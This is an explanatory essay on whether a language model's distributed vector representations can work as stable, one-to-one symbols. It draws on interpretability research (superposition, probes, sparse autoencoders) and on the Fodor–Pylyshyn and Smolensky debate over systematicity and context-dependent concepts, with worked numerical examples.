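# Stable, one-to-one meaning in the distributed representations of language models

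## What it would take for a vector to have one stable meaning

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Given the words so far, it computes a probability for each possible continuation, and chatbots such as ChatGPT produce their answers by repeating this step. The model first turns each piece of text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The network's layers then turn these vectors into new vectors, from which the model computes its prediction.

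In older AI programs that used symbols, the programmer decided what each symbol stood for. In a program about animals, the symbol CAT stood for cats everywhere and for nothing else. Training sets the numbers in a language model, and nobody decides what they stand for. Information about cats usually occupies many of the numbers in a vector, and each of those numbers also carries information about other things. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such a representation can still work as a symbol does, with one representation for one meaning and the same pairing across texts and models. They disagree partly about meaning itself, and partly because "the representation of cat" could refer to several different things inside a model.

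### From a word to its vectors

Before the network processes a text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, gives 50,000 to 200,000 tokens as the typical size of a model's vocabulary, with parts of words making up 30 to 40 percent of it. The usual method builds the vocabulary from frequency, so a common word tends to get its own token and a rare one is split. Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, splits "corkscrew" into "c" (with the space before it), "orks" and "crew". *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) compares brain recordings with one vector per word, so it uses the vector of "crew" for "corkscrew". Another model may split the word differently or leave it whole.

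Each token in the vocabulary has a stored vector, called its token embedding. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 201,088 tokens and vectors of 2,880 numbers for two models that anyone can download, so each model's embedding table holds about 579 million numbers. The model looks up the same 2,880 numbers every time the token "bank" appears, whatever the surrounding text.

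The numbers in an embedding already carry information about meaning. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (Grindrod and Grindrod, 2025) uses an algorithm to sort the 50,265 embeddings of RoBERTa-base, an older and smaller model, into 200 clusters by proximity. It sets aside 74 clusters, mostly because they held only word parts or special symbols. Among the rest, it lists 67 as the clearer cases of words grouped by meaning, including one cluster for body parts, one for time zones and one for words to do with smell. The lists also show that one word can have several embeddings. "God" with a space before it, "God" without one and lower-case "god" are separate entries, each with its own vector.

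Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, describes how each layer updates a token's vector, starting from its embedding. The layer first computes three shorter vectors (a query, a key and a value) from each token's vector. It compares the token's query with the keys of the surrounding tokens, and the better the match, the more of the other token's value goes into a weighted sum. The layer adds that sum to the token's own vector. This step, called attention, brings in context. The layer then maps the vector to a longer one, applies a non-linear function, shrinks it back to its original length and adds the result as well. The output is an activation vector of the same length as the embedding, and the next layer starts from it. The larger gpt-oss model has 36 layers, so each token in a text goes through 36 activation vectors after its embedding.

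Barolo compares "I went to the river bank" with "I deposited money at the bank". The model starts from the same embedding for "bank" in both. Attention then mixes in information from "river" in one sentence and from "deposited" and "money" in the other, and the vectors end up very different. The vectors also differ, though less, when the word keeps the same sense, as in "She walked to the bank" and "He drove to the bank". In Llama and most chat models, attention uses only the current and earlier positions, so "river" in "the bank of the river" can't affect the vector computed at "bank". Two occurrences of a word get the same activation vector only if everything before them is the same, so activation vectors hardly ever recur across texts, although embeddings do.

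Philosophers of language have long debated how much a word's standing meaning determines what it means on a particular occasion. Grindrod and Grindrod point out that the same question arises for a model's embedding and activation vectors.

### What does the representing, and what it represents

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle, which is the item that does the representing, from the content, which is what it represents. AI researchers often use one word, "feature", for both. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects examples from a widely read 2020 paper by Chris Olah and colleagues, where features are "connected by weights" in one place and "dog related" in another. Only something inside a network can have weights attached to it, whereas "dog related" describes what a feature is about. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic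 Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend keeping the two senses apart, because finding which contents a model has learned to represent is a different investigation from finding which internal items carry them. In the content sense, a feature is a property that a model represents as a unit, such as positive sentiment, and the vehicle is the neuron or direction that carries it.

Engineers also use "representation" loosely, for almost any pattern of numbers inside a network. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) defends that habit as useful for engineering, but holds that a serious theory of representation must explain how a state can have determinate content when it is statistically related to many things at once.

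The problem of content is to explain what makes a vector represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) reports that the main theories have converged on two conditions: the vehicle, here the vector, must carry information about the thing it represents, and the system must use that information in what it does next.

This is a different problem from concept individuation, which is about when two vehicles count as the same concept. We can make progress on sameness without a theory of content. Grindrod describes a criterion that people who work with word vectors already use, under which two models capture a word's meaning in the same way to the extent that the word has the same nearest neighbours in both. To apply it to "cat", we compare the words nearest to "cat" in each model, without needing to explain how the word relates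 to cats.

A theory of content may not settle whether two contents are the same. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both pick out the planet Venus. If content is the object picked out, the two phrases have the same content. But a person can believe that the morning star is a planet and deny that the evening star is, so many philosophers since Gottlob Frege have counted two concepts here. A model with a separate vehicle for each phrase would break the rule of one vehicle per content on the first way of counting and obey it on Frege's, even though the network itself is the same in both cases.

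*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) used the distinction between a vehicle and what it represents to limit the causal claim it makes from its experiments on four models. A vector taken from one model may well have orderly effects in another, which is evidence about the vehicle, but it takes further argument to show what the vector represents.

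### A distributed code can be one-to-one

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gives the classic definitions. In a local representation, each entity has its own computing unit. In a distributed representation, a pattern over many units represents each entity, and each unit helps represent many entities. A distributed representation can still be one-to-one, even with only two units, though people often infer that it cannot.

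In a local code with two units, the pair of values (1, 0) represents cat and (0, 1) represents dog. Rotating the plane by about 53 degrees changes cat to (0.6, 0.8) and dog to (−0.8, 0.6). The code now fits the 1986 definition of a distributed one, since both units take part in representing both animals. Neither unit means anything by itself. For example, a value of 0.6 in the second unit could come from dog at full strength or from cat at three-quarters strength.

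No information has been lost, however. The amount of cat is the dot product of the state with the cat vector, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. If the network has cat at strength 2 and dog at strength 1, the state is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) + (−0.8, 0.6) = (0.4, 2.2). Its dot product with cat is 0.24 + 1.76 = 2, and with dog it is −0.32 + 1.32 = 1. Both readings are exact because the two vectors are perpendicular, so their dot product with each other is zero. Animals and vehicles still match one-to-one, but the vehicles are now directions in the space of possible states instead of units.

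Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, calls a rotated local code distributed only in a trivial sense, because rotation leaves the geometry unchanged. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, observe that if you applied a linear transformation such as a rotation to every word embedding in a language model and undid it in the weights that follow, the model would behave identically even though the numbers in its vectors were completely different. The same holds for the running vector that the model's layers keep adding to, so there is no reason to expect its 1,407th number, for example, to have a meaning of its own. Some parts of a network do have special axes, because the network applies a function to each number there separately, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for these axes.

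A code can also be distributed because it describes things in parts. Olah borrows an example with coloured shapes from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. One unit stands for red, another for circle, and a red circle switches on both. The red circle has no unit to itself, but each unit has exactly one content, so this code poses little problem for the view that representations are symbols. In a dense code, four units that are each on or off make sixteen patterns, and each pattern stands for one coloured shape. Whole patterns still match coloured shapes one-to-one, but for most colours, no single direction picks out the colour.

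The dense code represents more items than it has units, and some writers define distribution as this kind of sharing. *Distributed Representation*, a philosophy thesis on connectionist models, defines it as "semantic superposition", where a single point in the space represents many contents at the same time. Distribution in that sense does threaten one-to-one meaning, but the rotation shows that it doesn't have to under the 1986 definition.

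### Three features in two dimensions

A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, so a network that stores a third feature there has to use directions that are not all perpendicular. Storing more features than there are dimensions in this way is called superposition.

Take three unrelated features, cat, tax and violin, and give them vectors of length 1 spaced 120 degrees apart: cat (1, 0), tax (−0.5, 0.87), violin (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two is −0.5. If cat alone is active at strength 1, the readings are 1 for cat and −0.5 for each of the others, though neither tax nor violin has anything to do with the text. The unwanted readings are interference. A threshold that turns every negative number into zero (engineers call it a ReLU) removes them and leaves exactly the right answer. With more than one feature active, it does worse:

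| Active features and strengths | Readings: cat, tax, violin | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cat 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Cat 1, tax 0.2 | 0.9, −0.3, −0.6 | 0.9, 0, 0 |
| Cat 1, tax 1 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three at 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When a weak feature occurs with a strong one, the weak one is lost. When two strong features occur together, each is read at half strength. Adding the same amount to all three strengths never changes the vector, so three equally strong features look the same as none, and the vector alone doesn't determine the strengths. The code works only because the features seldom occur together.

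The three directions and three features are paired one-to-one. But the reading along the cat direction falls by half the strength of the tax feature, so it depends on tax as well as cats.

Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn such arrangements. Their networks were trained to compress a list of feature strengths into fewer numbers and then rebuild the list, with a ReLU at the end. Given five features and two dimensions, a network trained on data in which the features were always active kept only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions.

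In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so their dot product is about 0.31. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) identifies positive overlaps like this as the harmful kind, because a threshold at zero lets them through. The networks of Elhage and colleagues learned to subtract a constant before the threshold, which filters out small positive overlaps.

Large models can fit far more nearly perpendicular directions than a plane can. A space of 2,880 dimensions holds at most 2,880 perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with the dimension. Superposition is useful when features are rare, and most features of language are (the paper's example is that few tokens refer to Martin Luther King). Superposition in real language models is therefore plausible, but the experiments used invented data and tiny networks,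 and the researchers call it "very unclear" what carries over.

Overlap can also be useful, and Hinton and colleagues considered it a main attraction of distributed codes. If the patterns for chimpanzee and gorilla overlap, a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions will automatically extend this to gorillas. Hinton and colleagues called this effect generalisation when the items were related and interference when they were not.

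### Taking "stable" and "one-to-one" apart

One-to-one meaning requires that each vehicle have one content and that each content have one vehicle. Either condition can fail without the other. The first fails in an example the LessWrong post quotes from Olah's 2020 paper, in which part of an image model responds to cats' faces, furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars. The second would fail in a model that had one direction for cats in stories and an unrelated one for cats in veterinary records.

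The second failure is harder to rule out, because finding one vehicle does not show that there are no others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes this point about refusal. Researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing a request, but this direction may be only one of several ways the model represents refusal, or only part of one.

Most of the evidence comes from three methods. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off activation vectors, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular. In a causal intervention, researchers change an internal state, for instance by erasing that information, and observe how the output changes. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activation vectors from a few active items, called latents, in a large dictionary. Each method has limits.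 For example, Olah notes that a probe would detect "red" even in a code where each unit represents one coloured shape and no unit represents a colour alone.

"Stable" can also mean two things. Constancy across contexts means that a vehicle keeps its content from one text to another. Constancy across dictionaries means that two sparse autoencoders run on the same model find the same items. Williams and colleagues report that they often do not, because the number of items and how fine-grained they are depend on the experimenter's settings, which researchers have no principled way to choose. Many in the field treat this as a defect in the tool. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition, any more than an organism has one correct level of description. If they are right, two different dictionaries need not conflict.

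Testing whether meaning is constant across models, including two training runs of the same design, requires either a translation between their spaces or a criterion that ignores coordinates, such as shared nearest neighbours. The numbers can't be matched directly, since RoBERTa's vectors have 768 numbers and those of gpt-oss have 2,880. Even when the lengths are equal, the rotation argument applies, and (1, 0) in one network may have the same meaning as (0.6, 0.8) in another. If a translation is used, its flexibility must be limited, because a flexible enough one could match almost anything to anything.

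All of these demands apply to whatever carries the meaning, and researchers have proposed several candidates. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and circuit components among the things that interpretability papers have called features. Neurons look unpromising in language models because, according to Elhage and colleagues, they rarely seem to correspond to clean features. Token embeddings are constant across contexts by construction, but "bank" has one embedding for two meanings, and "corkscrew" has no embedding of its own in Llama. A whole activation vector makes a poor symbol because it almost never recurs and carries information about grammar, topic and much else besides the word.

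A direction is a better candidate than a single activation vector because it can stay fixed while the vectors change from sentence to sentence, with only the reading along it going up and down. Most claims that models have something like symbols are claims about directions. A region of the space is another candidate. If all the activation vectors for "bank" near talk of rivers fall close together, the whole neighbourhood could count as a single vehicle despite the variation inside it, provided there is some non-arbitrary way to draw the boundary. Some contents may need more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) points to small networks that arrange their inputs in circles and lattices, and a position on a circle, like the hour on a clock face, takes two dimensions to represent.

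## The symbolic view: one symbol for each concept

Philosophers set demanding requirements for internal symbols decades before anyone looked for them in language models. According to the language of thought hypothesis, thinking uses internal symbols that combine as words do in sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* traces the idea to medieval writers such as William of Ockham and credits its modern revival to a 1975 book by Jerry Fodor. Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) gives the best-known argument for the hypothesis and directs it against the neural networks of the time, then called connectionist models.

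Both sides agreed that a network's states can have content, but they disagreed about whether those states have parts with content of their own. Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two toy machines that infer A from "A and B". The first has a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P&Q" appears on it, the machine writes P. The second is a network in which a node labelled "A&B" excites a node labelled "A". On the tape, the expression "A&B" physically contains an "A", and the machine's rule depends on that. In the network, neither node is part of the other. The label "A&B" contains an "A", but the labels are there for the reader, and the network would run the same way with different ones.

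### The argument from systematicity

People can understand sentences they have never seen before, and there seems to be no longest possible sentence. A finite brain could manage this by building complex thoughts out of a limited stock of simple ones. The psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland questioned whether the ability is unlimited, pointing out that hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn attribute this difficulty to limited memory, since people easily follow other sentences with clauses inside clauses, such as those in the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built. But they base their case on a different premise, which is harder to deny.

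That premise is systematicity: the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others. No native speaker of English can say that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John. Someone who had memorised a phrase book might well be able to say only one of these, because each entry can be learned without the others. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that thought is systematic too, since understanding a sentence involves thinking the thought it expresses. They think this is also true of animal thought, with some exceptions. They would bet that an animal that can learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle can usually learn to pick the one where the triangle is larger.

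Constituents would explain this. If people build both thoughts from JOHN, LOVES and THE GIRL (capitals mark concepts) with the same rule, anyone who can think one can think the other. In a network with one node per thought, nothing connects the two. A designer could put in both nodes, but Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that this only stipulates systematicity, and that a theory has to supply a mechanism that produces it. The explanation also needs general rules of combination, because a symbol system whose grammar allowed JOHN only as the one who loves would have constituents and still be unsystematic.

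Shared parts explain why two thoughts are related in meaning only if the parts mean the same in both. Someone who understands "brown dog" and "cat" can work out "brown cat" if "brown" contributes the same meaning to both phrases. Fodor and Pylyshyn use the example of "brown cow", which entails "brown". The inference from "It is a brown cow" to "It is brown" would fail if "brown" meant brown before a noun but dead after "is".

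They support this point with the inference that turtles are slower than Ferraris because turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris. This is valid only if "slower than" refers to the same relation each time. It isn't enough for both premises to use transitive relations, meaning relations that hold between A and C whenever they hold between A and B and between B and C. "Furrier than" is also transitive, but "turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are furrier than Ferraris" don't imply that turtles are slower than Ferraris.

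Fodor and Pylyshyn's official principle is weaker than this example suggests. It requires a word to make "approximately the same semantic contribution" everywhere, and only to the extent that the language is systematic. Idioms such as "kick the bucket" are exceptions. Fodor and Pylyshyn explain away other apparent exceptions. They treat "chicken" as ambiguous between the animal in "feed the chicken" and the food in "chicken to eat", because if the context itself could create the animal meaning, "feed the veal" ought to work too. They give "good" the same meaning in "a good book" and "a good rest", which is that the thing answers to our interest in things of its kind.

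Each of these replies is plausible, but together they make the principle hard to refute, since a defender can often redescribe a shift in meaning as an ambiguity or a blank. The word "approximately" is also too weak for the turtle example, where the conclusion is guaranteed only if the meaning stays exactly the same. Paul Smolensky, a leading connectionist, held that a family resemblance between a concept's representations in different contexts is enough.

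Another objection is that sentences aren't the only systematic representations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* reports David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson's argument that maps are systematic too. A map that can show Boston north of New York can also show New York north of Boston, though maps have no smallest units corresponding to words. This objection challenges the idea of mental sentences more than the idea of fixed meanings, because nobody could read a new map unless a red dot stood for a city wherever it appeared.

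### What counts as a constituent

In Fodor's sense, a constituent is a part that occurs whenever the whole does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that it must also have a meaning of its own. In "dogs bark and cats purr", for example, "dogs bark" is a constituent, but "bark and cats" is not, because it means nothing by itself. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* allows the parts to follow one another in time, as in a spoken sentence, instead of lying side by side. Fodor and Pylyshyn add that the physical states that realise the symbols, and the physical relations between them, must cause the system's behaviour, so it is not enough for a system to contain structured expressions.

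Fodor and Pylyshyn say that a single symbol can be a pattern spread over many neurons, even if the pattern has no meaningful parts, or constituents. So language models' use of distributed representations doesn't count against the symbolic view. It doesn't count in favour of the view either, because a pattern can have thousands of physical parts without having any constituents.

Some connectionists proposed that the units have content, and that a concept such as CUP is a set of small features, including "has a handle". Fodor and Pylyshyn answer that "has a handle" would then belong to the definition of CUP without being a constituent of it, just as the phrase "unmarried man" defines the word "bachelor" but is not part of it.

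A representation of a sentence must encode more than which concepts are present. Suppose a network has three perpendicular vectors, **j** for John, **l** for loving and **m** for Mary, and represents "John loves Mary" as the sum **j** + **l** + **m**. Dot products recover all three exactly, as in the example of cat and dog. But "Mary loves John" has the same sum, so the sum doesn't determine who loves whom.

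A network could instead use separate vectors for John as lover and John as beloved. Fodor and Pylyshyn object that these vectors would be no more related to each other than to the vector for any other feature, which leaves systematicity again unexplained. They also point out that the proposal fails when there are two relations. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" and "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" have the same features: John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates and Sally-patient. A system with real constituents needs some physical record of how they are arranged, and the same representation of John has to be able to fill either role.

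### A concept as a referent plus a symbol

Aydede (1998), in *Fodor on Concepts and Frege Puzzles*, summarizes Fodor's later view, from the book *Concepts*, that a concept is an ordered pair of a referent and a type of symbol. The concept DOG is the pair ⟨dogs, #dog#⟩, where #dog# is whatever internal symbol refers to dogs. Fodor holds that #dog# refers to dogs because of a lawful causal connection with them.

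On this account, most concepts expressed by single words have no internal structure. This is a form of atomism, which *Atomism, pluralism, and conceptual content* defines as the view that relations to other concepts are not part of a concept's identity. COW is the same concept in BROWN COW and DANGEROUS COW, and a person could have the concept COW without having HERBIVORE.

Atomists argue that the alternatives don't combine properly. If a concept were a bundle of typical features, PET FISH should inherit its features from PET and FISH. But people think of a typical pet fish as living in a bowl, unlike a typical pet or a typical fish. *Atomism, pluralism, and conceptual content* replies that concepts only have to be *able* to combine without picking up new features. For systematicity, this seems right, because a concept with internal structure would serve as well as an atom if it brought the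 same structure to every combination. The argument from systematicity therefore supports constant meaning, but it doesn't show that concepts are atoms.

The pair includes a symbol because reference alone can't distinguish the concepts of the evening star and the morning star (Hesperus and Phosphorus), which both refer to Venus. Philosophers call such examples Frege cases. Aydede (2000), in *On the Type/Token Relation of Mental Representations*, uses the example of Oedipus, who wanted not to marry his mother but married Jocasta without knowing that she was his mother. If we describe his thoughts only by whom they refer to, he wanted both to marry Jocasta and not to marry her. His behaviour makes sense if he had two symbols for her and hadn't connected them.

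Frege thought that such concepts differ in meaning. Fodor disagrees. He imagines someone who knows only that Jackson was a painter and that Pollock was a painter. This person associates the same information with both names, but can still wonder whether they belong to one man. Fodor concludes that two concepts can differ, as two words can, even when they have the same meaning.

The symbolic view thus requires each symbol to have only one content, but it allows any number of symbols for the same referent. A language model could have two unrelated directions for Venus, one active in texts about the evening star and the other in texts about the morning star, and still fit this view. It would not fit if a single direction stood for Venus in some texts and for income tax in others. The word "bank" would need two internal symbols, one for each meaning, however many embeddings it has.

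### When are two states the same symbol?

The symbolic view assumes that we can tell when the same symbol has occurred twice. We identify printed letters by their shape, but thoughts have no visible shape. *Concepts, Symbols, and Computation* faults the tradition that follows Fodor for never specifying what a mental symbol is. This difficulty, known as the typing problem, arises both within one mind or machine and between two. Fodor can't ignore the problem of matching symbols between people, because he insists that people share concepts. Psychologists use generalisations such as "thirsty people seek water" to explain what many people do, and these generalisations apply across people only if their concepts match.

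Aydede examines three ways to decide when two states are occurrences of the same symbol. One is to compare their content. If content is reference, this method gives Oedipus a single symbol for his mother and Jocasta, although symbols were meant to distinguish these two ways of thinking of the same woman.

Another way to decide whether two symbols are the same is to compare their physical properties. Two people could then share the belief that snow is white only if their brains matched in the relevant physical respects, which Aydede considers extremely unlikely. Neural networks raise the same difficulty because, as the rotation argument shows, two networks can behave identically with different numbers in their vectors. A physical criterion is more promising within one network, where we can at least check whether the same direction at the same layer is active in two texts.

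The third, functional option is to count two states as the same symbol if they have the same causal role. Thoughts containing #bachelor#, for instance, tend to cause thoughts containing #unmarried#. We could list all such tendencies and identify each symbol by its place in the pattern. But suppose one person also tends to infer that bachelors are neurotic and another doesn't. If every tendency counts, their symbols are different, and hardly any two people will share any symbols. If only some count, we need a principle for choosing them. Aydede considers counting only tendencies that hold as a matter of law, whatever people happen to believe. That would leave too few to tell all the symbols apart. For example, the step from #cat# to #animal# doesn't distinguish #cat# from #dog#, because #dog# leads to #animal# too.

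Fodor had long used this objection against philosophers who identify a concept's meaning with its role in inference. Aydede argues that it applies equally to Fodor's own symbols, since anyone giving an account of causal roles must make the same choice, whether they call the roles meanings or syntax.

Fodor proposed a precise test for whether two marks on a computing machine's tape are the same symbol. They are if, for every process the machine could run, swapping one for the other would lead to the same output state. Engineers can run a version of this test on a neural network by replacing one internal state with another and checking whether the output changes. The literal test is too strict for a language model, because slightly different activation vectors usually give slightly different probabilities. Engineers therefore have to choose how much difference to tolerate, which the test does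 not specify.

The test has a worse problem when it compares marks in different machines, because "the same output state" means a state of one particular machine. Aydede tries to extend the test by asking whether two machines would treat the marks alike in every context. This requires the machines to have the same architecture and program, and perhaps the same stored information. Two copies of one language model pass trivially, but two models trained separately would generally fail because their weights differ.

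The philosopher Susan Schneider accepts much of this drawback. According to the review of *The Language of Thought* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, her book identifies a symbol by its total computational role, while the symbol's content is fixed by its relation to what it refers to. Hardly any two people would then share symbols. According to *On Individuating LOT Symbols*, one of her answers is that psychology also has laws that apply to content rather than to symbols.

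Aydede considers a similar retreat on Fodor's behalf and finds it insufficient. When a frightened crowd runs towards Superman, we explain this by saying they believe Superman is over there. They wouldn't have run towards Clark Kent, though he is the same man. The members of the crowd share something more fine-grained than reference, and if they don't share symbols, the theory has nothing to identify it with. Aydede thinks there must be an answer, since people give such explanations successfully all the time, but he doesn't claim to have one.

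The symbolic view is therefore much more definite about symbols within one language model than across two. It requires the same vehicle to recur with the same content within a model. It can allow that two models both refer to cats, but it has no agreed criterion for whether they use the same symbol.

### What a language model would have to contain

Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that one can build a symbol-processing machine out of a neural network, just as one can build it out of other parts. In *Systematicity redux*, McLaughlin (2009) presents the consequence as a dilemma for connectionist theories of the mind. A theory that can't explain systematicity is inadequate, and one that explains it by building a language of thought out of network parts is not an alternative to the language of thought. If a language model contained a language of thought built this way, the symbolic view would be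 true of it.

Suppose a model reads "the brown dog chased the white cat" and "the white dog chased the brown cat". The symbolic view requires the model's internal states for both sentences to include the same vehicle for brown, by a standard of sameness that researchers set beforehand. Something else in each state must tie brown to the dog in the first sentence and to the cat in the second. Later layers must use the vehicle, so that swapping it for the vehicle for black changes the model's answers about the dog's colour in the first sentence and the cat's in the second, but not its answers about who chased whom. The same operations must work for other colours and animals.

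The model's input already meets a small part of this requirement. "Brown" has the same embedding in both sentences, and the word order records which animal is which. But these symbols are English words, which can be ambiguous. The symbolic view is about what the model computes from them, and attention starts mixing information from the surrounding words into each vector in the first layer.

Success at systematic tasks would not show that the model meets these conditions. If it correctly answered who chased whom in thousands of sentences unlike any in its training data, that would be good evidence against a memorised phrase book, but not evidence of constituents. A network with a separate node for every thought could give the same answers if it had all the right nodes. Language models are also trained on text written by people who were already systematic. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested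 that learning a language is what makes a mind systematic, and Fodor objected that nobody had explained how an unsystematic mind could learn one. A model that starts from random weights and becomes systematic would show that such learning is possible, but its answers alone wouldn't show whether it had acquired constituents.

A model's failure would also be inconclusive. Fodor and Pylyshyn attribute people's trouble with convoluted sentences to limited memory, and a model with symbols could fail on long sentences for a similar reason.

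Researchers ran into this difficulty with much smaller networks. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) notes that quite a number of these had been proposed as answers to Fodor and Pylyshyn, and that it was generally unclear whether they succeeded. One reason is that, as the philosopher Tim van Gelder pointed out, a system can build a representation from parts, and break it down into them again, without the representation physically containing them. For example, if 3 stands for brown and 7 for dog, their product, 21, can stand for brown dog. Factoring 21 recovers 3 and 7, but neither digit appears in "21". A machine that worked directly on such products could answer every question about brown dogs correctly and still lack constituents in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense.

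## The view that a concept's representation varies with its context

Smolensky agreed with Fodor and Pylyshyn that thoughts have parts, but he denied that a part has to be the same each time it occurs. On his view, a network uses one pattern for coffee when it represents a cup of coffee and a similar but different pattern when it represents a can of coffee. If language models work this way, a concept has a family of related patterns instead of a single one.

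### The coffee example

*Proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) takes the idea for its main example from a 1984 debate, in which Pylyshyn suggested finding a network's representation of coffee by subtracting its representation of a cup without coffee from its representation of a cup with coffee. Smolensky imagines a network whose units stand for small features. A cup with coffee activates units for an upright container with a handle, a hot liquid, a burnt odour, a brown liquid with a flat top, a brown liquid with curved sides and bottom, and a brown liquid touching porcelain. Subtracting the representation of the empty cup removes the container feature and leaves the other five.

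Those five features describe coffee as it is in a cup. But the subtraction could just as well start from a can with coffee, a tree with coffee or a man with coffee. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* gives the results:

| Starting point | What remains as "coffee" |
|---|---|
| Cup with coffee | Hot brown liquid with a burnt odour, shaped like the inside of a cup and touching porcelain |
| Can with coffee | Burnt-smelling granules stacked in a cylinder |
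| Tree with coffee | Brown beans hanging in mid-air |
| Man with coffee | A cup with coffee |

Smolensky concludes that we can divide such patterns into concepts only approximately. For example, "brown liquid touching porcelain" belongs to the combination of coffee and cup, not to either alone. He thinks approximate sameness is enough, because similar patterns have similar effects on the rest of the network. In his network, context changes the pattern for coffee itself, whereas in a symbolic system the context consists of the other symbols around the symbol for coffee.

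*Connectionist Languages of Thought* objects that the example gets the contents wrong. If one unit means "hot liquid" and another means "burnt odour", the two together should mean "hot liquid with a burnt odour" in any context. The pattern in the first row would then stand for a certain kind of hot drink instead of for coffee. One test is whether the network's pattern for a cup with coffee would also respond to a cup of coffee beans, and as Smolensky describes it, it wouldn't. To represent the drink, the granules and the beans as the same stuff, the network would need something else that all three activate, which could be an ordinary symbol for coffee.

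The objection is strongest where the patterns have little in common. The tree pattern, as listed, shares no feature with the cup pattern, although the two would overlap if the network had a separate unit for "brown". But patterns can have a common direction even if no feature occurs in all of them. Suppose that coffee is (1, 1, 0) in a cup, (0, 1, 1) in a can and (1, 0, 1) on a tree. Each pair shares a feature, but no feature occurs in all three. The dot product of each pattern with (1, 1, 1) is 2, whereas a pattern with a single active feature would give 1. If later layers use this dot product to recognise coffee, a defender of symbols can call the direction (1, 1, 1) the symbol for coffee and treat the rest of each pattern as context. Smolensky's description fits better if later layers respond differently to each pattern.

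### Binding fillers to roles

The coffee example leaves out who does what to whom. Adding the vectors for John, loving and Mary gives the same sum whether John loves Mary or Mary loves John. Smolensky therefore multiplies the vector for each person or thing (the filler) by a vector for its role, then adds the results. Attaching a filler to a role in this way is called binding.

*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) defines the tensor product of two vectors as every number in one multiplied by every number in the other. Suppose John is (1, 2), Mary is (2, −1), the role of lover is (0.6, 0.8) and the role of beloved is (−0.8, 0.6). The verb would need a role too, but two are enough to show the method. For John as lover, the products are 1 × 0.6, 1 × 0.8, 2 × 0.6 and 2 × 0.8.

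| Represented | Pattern |
|---|---|
| John as lover | 0.6, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 |
| Mary as beloved | −1.6, 1.2, 0.8, −0.6 |
| John loves Mary (the sum of the rows above) | −1, 2, 2, 1 |
| Mary loves John | 0.4, 2.2, −2.2, 0.4 |

We can find the lover in "John loves Mary" by taking the dot product of the lover vector with the first two numbers of the pattern, and then with the last two. This gives −0.6 + 1.6 = 1 and 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, or (1, 2), which is the vector for John. The same calculation with the beloved vector gives 0.8 + 1.2 = 2 and −1.6 + 0.6 = −1, or (2, −1), which is the vector for Mary.

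Recovery is exact here because the role vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. Smolensky, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, gives a weaker condition that still allows exact recovery. Each role must have only one filler, and the role vectors must be linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a sum of multiples of the others. If lover is (1, 0) and beloved is (0.6, 0.8), their dot product is 0.6, and the pattern for "John loves Mary" becomes (2.2, 1.6, 1.4, −0.8). Multiplying by the lover vector then gives (2.2, 1.4), which is John plus 0.6 times Mary. To get John exactly, the network has to multiply by (1, −0.75) instead, whose dot product is 1 with lover and 0 with beloved. A network without that vector could still identify John by comparing the approximate answer with the possible fillers, because (2.2, 1.4) is closer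 to John than to Mary.

With three roles in two dimensions, the fillers can no longer generally be recovered exactly. If the role vectors are 120 degrees apart, like cat, tax and violin in the earlier example, multiplying by one of them gives its filler minus half of each of the other two. Smolensky regards this gradual loss of accuracy as an advantage over a network with a separate slot for each role, which works perfectly until the slots are full and then can't store anything more.

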